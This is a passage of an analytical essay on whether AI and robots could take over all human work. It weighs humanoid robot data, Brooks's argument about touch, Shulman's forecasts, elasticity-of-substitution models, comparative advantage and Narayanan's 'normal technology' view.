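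Most of these robots are not replacing workers. Counterpoint Research reports that more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 machines in total. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter, and that parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Rising shipments are therefore weak evidence that humanoids are becoming useful workers.

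MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoid robots in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". A robot half as fast as a person could still do twice as much in a week if it never stopped, but today's robots have to stop for charging and repairs. The comparison also covers only the tasks that factories have chosen to give the robots.

This shows that the expansion Shulman forecasts would start from a small base, and that the robots people can buy now are not the ones he described. It doesn't refute his forecast, which begins after AI has automated research.

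### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks the companies training humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he says the humanoid makers Tesla and Figure plan to train their robots mainly on video of people doing things with their hands. Video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

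Brooks argues that AI had more help learning other skills from raw data than people think. Speech recognition uses signal processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs, and image recognition uses a network structure that researchers modeled on the visual system. Engineers have no comparable way to record, store and replay touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

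Brooks knows the field well, but he has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and some investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids. His argument also has a weak point, which he partly acknowledges. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the world to use language well, but language models became fluent without it. Robots may likewise find substitutes for touch. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which suggests that good software can make up for crude hands in some jobs. The numbed woman also lit the match eventually. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked around the clock would do about as much in a week as a person working 40 hours. When a reader raised the issue of speed, Brooks replied that this missed his point,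 because he thinks robots won't learn the tasks at all with current methods.

Other people in robotics expect much faster progress. Scientific American quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who in March 2025 described the problem as "a few-years-away". But the magazine reports that most humanoids are still learning from human operators or in simulators. Anthropic found that general repair work is still largely beyond robots, which fits Brooks's view of current machines better than Huang's optimism.

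Brooks and Shulman disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brooks rejects current methods of training robots and the idea of giving them a human shape, but he expects many robots with wheels and simple grippers within fifteen years. Shulman also said that wheels "work pretty well", and he assumed a vast force of AI researchers who could invent touch sensors and ways to learn from them. The lack of touch data may be a bigger problem for Shulman's earlier stage, in which AI coaches people. A headset can show an AI how a worker holds a wrench, but not how tight the bolt feels. An AI trained without touch data would struggle to teach that part of the job, although the worker could learn it by practice.

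### If capable robots never come

If robots never became good enough, Shulman's second stage would continue, with people serving as hands for AI. He thought this alone would increase production enormously. An Epoch AI essay estimates how large the gain might be if AI automated all remote work and nothing else. Its author had a language model sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and the model classified 34% of them as work a person could do remotely.

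The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how readily one input can replace another. The essay uses the formula

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, R is remote work, N is all other work, A is the level of technology and α is the 34% share. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ).

The pessimistic case uses an elasticity of 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. Economists often use this value for substitution between food and other goods, since other goods are a poor replacement for food. If R and N both start at 1 and remote work then becomes practically unlimited, output rises only to 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its old level, because the other work limits it. The essay also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move into physical and other on-site jobs. N then grows by about a quarter, and output roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 10, output grows more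 than tenfold.

The author thinks the higher figure is more likely, partly because about a third of US workers shifted to remote work during the pandemic, yet the economy shrank by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. But an accountant who works from home is still doing accounting, so the shift shows that many people didn't need to be in the office and is little evidence of whether extra accounting can make up for a missing electrician. The author grants that many jobs may have been possible to do remotely all along, but argues that automating them would then still have a large effect. Studies of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones offer somewhat better support, with most estimates between 1 and 3.

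In the pessimistic case, almost all income would go to people who do work that AI can't do remotely. A robot that could do even part of that work would be extremely valuable, so the less AI could achieve without robots, the more companies would pay to develop them.

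## The dispute since 2024 over jobs that might stay human

If companies build capable robots, anyone who still expects some jobs to stay human needs a reason other than machines' manual ability. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed the reasons he had heard, many of them from economists. Some jobs, such as running a company, seem to need human judgment. In others, customers may want a person or the law may require one.

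### Running a company

Some economists had told Shulman that no matter how much research AI did, companies would still need managers, marketers and entrepreneurs. He replied that people learn these jobs, so an AI that could learn any occupation the way people do would learn them too. He said that several capable economists had rejected the idea of explosive growth because they implicitly assumed AI would fail at many jobs, and that some later changed their views significantly.

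This is a fair answer to an economist who grants that AI can learn every job and then makes an exception for management. It won't persuade someone who doubts that AI will ever learn to manage, because it rests on the assumption that AI will. For that person, Shulman has to rely on the existence argument, which leaves cost and timing open. Training AI to manage may also take a lot of compute. In Cotra's 2020 estimates, the compute needed for training rose steeply with the time a model must act before anyone can judge the result, and it can take years to tell whether entering a new market was the right decision.

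If AI can do the work, though, Shulman expects managers to be among the first workers it replaces. While chips are scarce, their owners will use them to replace the most expensive labor. Many of the American jobs that pay more than $100 an hour are in management, so those would be automated before jobs that pay $10.

### Looking after children

Shulman also disputed the claim that there will never be robot nannies, which he thought "maybe" came from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. He argued that a mature robot could offer what parents want from a nanny. It could be available day and night, draw on experience with millions of other children, and handle a medical emergency. It wouldn't get lazy when the parents were out, and they could adjust how strongly the child bonded with it.

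Some parents might still insist on a human caregiver. Shulman answered that if incomes are roughly equal, an hour of someone else's time costs about what you earn in an hour, so a parent would have to work all 168 hours of the week to pay for round-the-clock care. He joked that Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk could take turns serving each other dinner, but noted that no billionaire spends a fortune on being served by other billionaires.

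The argument depends on incomes being roughly equal. Rich families can hire nannies today because nannies earn much less than the families do, and this could continue in an automated economy that distributed its wealth unequally. Shulman expects governments to prevent that, since today's rates of redistribution would make everyone rich in an economy 100 times as large.

The argument is also weaker when one worker serves many customers. If a singer performs for two hours to 20,000 people who earn as much as she does, each of them has to work for less than a second to pay for her time. Fans also still follow human chess champions, though programs have been better than any human for many years. Live performance is therefore a better candidate for permanently human work than childcare.

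### Decisions reserved for people

If a law required a human to make certain decisions, Shulman expected that person to sign whatever the AI advisers proposed, much as chief executives and politicians already sign documents their staff have written. That person would still have a job, but the AI would do most of the work. The more a rule reduced output, the stronger the pressure to repeal it would be.

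Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers at Epoch AI, concluded in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting global coordination, which might be infeasible. Protecting a particular job is easier. A country that wants human judges can keep them whatever other countries do, because its courts, unlike its factories, don't have to compete with foreign ones. Legal protection is therefore likely to last longest in work that matters little to economic or military competition.

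### The Baumol objection

Shulman conceded that some things can't be copied. Robots could dig up more ancient artifacts, but there is only one original Mona Lisa. The closest equivalent in labor is work that customers value because a particular person, or at least a human, does it.

Economists use exceptions like these to argue against explosive growth. They appeal to the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending as other goods become cheap. Farming used to be most of the economy and is now a small part of it, while healthcare and education have grown more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If AI made almost everything cheap, the few things it couldn't improve might dominate spending and hold back total output. Karnofsky's worry about the last 1% of research follows the same reasoning.

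Shulman replied that human-only work that starts at 1% of the economy can reach 99% only if everything else has grown enormously. He thought that if everything else had grown a thousandfold, people would be consuming at least a hundred times as much overall. Whether he is right depends on the elasticity of substitution between human-only work and other goods.

As an illustration, suppose that human-only work starts at 1% of spending and its quantity stays fixed while everything else grows 1,000-fold. Output then grows by a factor of

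Y = [0.01 + 0.99 × 1000^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity. The last column shows what happens if people who lose other jobs move into human-only work and increase its quantity tenfold.

| Elasticity (σ) | Growth in output | Share of spending on human-only work | Growth in output with ten times as much human-only work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91-fold | 91% | About 500-fold |
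| 0.33 | 10-fold | Over 99.9% | About 100-fold |
| 0.2 | 3.2-fold | Over 99.9% | 32-fold |

Shulman's estimate is about right if the elasticity is 0.5, but far too high if it is 0.2. At 0.2, human-only work would already take 99% of spending by the time everything else had grown tenfold, and output would only have tripled.

But an elasticity of 0.2 implies very unusual preferences. People would have to find human services even harder to replace than food, for which economists often use 0.5. By the end of the illustration, an hour of human-only work would trade for a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times as much of everything else as it did at the start. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, it would trade for a million times as much.

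Shulman cited Erdil and Besiroglu's review for the conclusion that only "pretty implausible" values would prevent output from rising by orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu write that people who raise the human-preference objection may not be taking seriously an AI that can flexibly replace human labor. They also calculate that once such an AI exists, explosive growth wouldn't require any more new technology. If an AI as productive as an average American worker cost $15,000 to build, an economy that invested about a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even, and warn that such forecasts apply economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Shulman gave them feedback on the review and Open Philanthropy funded it, so it isn't independent support for him.

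Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, expect much slower growth. They modeled the future of the US economy based on how automation has affected it so far. In an earlier version of their paper, the acceleration from automation raised output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The main reason is "weak links". Tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution is below one), so the tasks that people still do limit output even after machines have taken over most of the others. This is a serious objection to predictions of rapid growth while automation is incomplete, but it doesn't show that any task will stay human forever.

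Shulman's reply is similarly limited, because it defends explosive growth but not the claim that people will be replaced in every job. At an elasticity of 0.5, the economy in the illustration is 91 times as large, and 91% of spending goes to work that only people can do. If such work exists and other goods are a poor substitute for it, people will end up with most of the income. To rule this out, Shulman would have to show that machines can provide an acceptable version of everything people do.

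### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that they can. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the knowledge of how to do any useful work with enough computing power, or "compute". The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

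where L is human labor, Q is the compute devoted to the work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. Restrepo assumes that α is finite for every kind of work and that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of compute.

He applies this even to care and therapy. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from an AI medical team far better than any human doctor because it lacked "the human touch". He argues that enough extra compute could make up for whatever the machine lacked, so such work would simply have a high α.

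Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work, which the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. He counts producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science as bottleneck work. He thinks supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging court cases, and he suspects it also includes academic economics.

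Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them. Growth would stall if any bottleneck were left to people alone, because the number of workers is limited. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the compute is more valuable elsewhere, such as in mastering fusion energy or defending against asteroids.

In both kinds of work, the cost of the compute that could replace a worker limits that worker's wage. If $8 of compute can do an hour of a hotel receptionist's work, hotels have no reason to pay a receptionist more than $8 an hour, and the job stays human only if receptionists work for less than that.

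Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labor's share of income falls toward zero, though this could take a while. If each worker is worth 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, then eight billion people are worth 8 × 10²⁴, or 8,000 times the 10²¹ that Restrepo gives for all the world's computers. Computing capacity would have to grow about 800,000-fold, or roughly 20 doublings, to guarantee that labor's share was below 1%.

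Workers don't have to become poorer when wages fall to a tiny share of income. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could otherwise earn more by producing as they used to in a zone without AI. He acknowledges that this proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as land. Individual workers can still lose a lot. If progress in algorithms sets the pace of automation, a worker's wage drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with the same skill could do.

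Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Fortune (2026) overstated his view when it reported that he argues most human work won't be. He accepts that machines could do every job but disputes that they would do every one more cheaply than people, so he expects that some people may keep their jobs.

The model's weakest assumption is that α is always finite. A fan who wants to hear a particular singer won't accept a better-sounding machine, though a parent may accept any doctor who can cure their child. If enough customers care who does the work, extra compute can't replace the worker, and labor's share doesn't have to fall to zero.

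### Comparative advantage

Josh Hendrickson, writing in the economics newsletter *Economic Forces*, thinks that people who forecast machines doing everything misunderstand how prices work. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that AI will be better than people at every task. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least, even if another producer is better at everything.

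In his example, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty gives up two carrots for each banana she grows and Adam gives up four, so Betty should grow the bananas. If a new technology makes Adam ten times as productive at both crops, he becomes much better than Betty at growing either one. But he still gives up four carrots for each banana, so Betty should still grow the bananas.

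An employer compares the cost of having a person do a task, w/L, with the cost of having AI do it, c/A. Here w is the wage, c is the price of compute, and L and A are how much of the task the person and the AI can do. As AI improves, Hendrickson expects demand for compute to raise its price and demand for labor to fall, until wages are low enough that people are cheaper than AI for some tasks. He also expects a richer economy to create new tasks.

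This makes it likely that people could find work, but not that they could live on the pay. Suppose AI can translate a page for 10 cents and clean a room for $1, and a person can do two pages or two rooms in an hour. An employer will hire the person to clean rooms, but only for less than $2 an hour. Hendrickson acknowledges that comparative advantage is little comfort if everyone is living at subsistence. People who are rich for other reasons might turn the job down, as Shulman expects human nannies to do.

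Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage wouldn't reserve bottleneck work for people. Betty can grow only five bananas, so if Adam's productivity keeps rising and everyone wants more of both bananas and carrots, he will eventually have to grow some bananas himself. Betty can still sell hers, but Adam's costs will then determine the price.

Whether she can live on that price depends partly on what else is scarce. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs if something limits AI but not people, such as a restriction on the land and energy that data centers may use. Without such a limit, he thinks AI using up the land and energy is a greater danger than AI taking all the jobs. Restrepo's guarantee about wages fails in that case. Hendrickson and Smith dispute that machines will replace people in every job,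 but neither needs to deny that machines could do every job.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to keep working for a different reason. He and Sayash Kapoor developed a view they call "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI with earlier technologies such as electricity. They think AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but that organizations will take decades to adapt to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) recalled that factory owners gained little from replacing their steam engines with electric power, and that factories laid out around electricity took 40 years to develop.

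Narayanan reported that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, but that their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but much less useful if it might fail at any task. He also estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result, and he thinks AI is not reducing that part.

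He pointed out that AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. This is good evidence that people can keep their jobs long after machines can do much of the work, but weaker evidence about AI that can do all of it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that economists had learned from past automation that displaced workers find other work, but that those workers found it because machines still couldn't do most thinking. He also agreed with Wiblin that adoption could speed up suddenly once AI could manage companies, since managers would no longer have to work out how to use it.

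Narayanan also has some doubts about AI's ability. He thinks AI is much better at tasks whose results can be checked, and that it is nowhere near matching the great leaps of human scientific creativity. AI's recent mathematical proofs count more against his claim about creativity than his claim about checkable tasks, since a computer can check the proofs.

Narayanan and Shulman disagree most about control. Shulman expects companies that let AI make the decisions to drive out those that don't. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well, and he wants governments to prevent it. He compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting. But he allows that keeping humans in control may become impossible in "some distant future", so he doesn't claim that any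 job will stay human forever.
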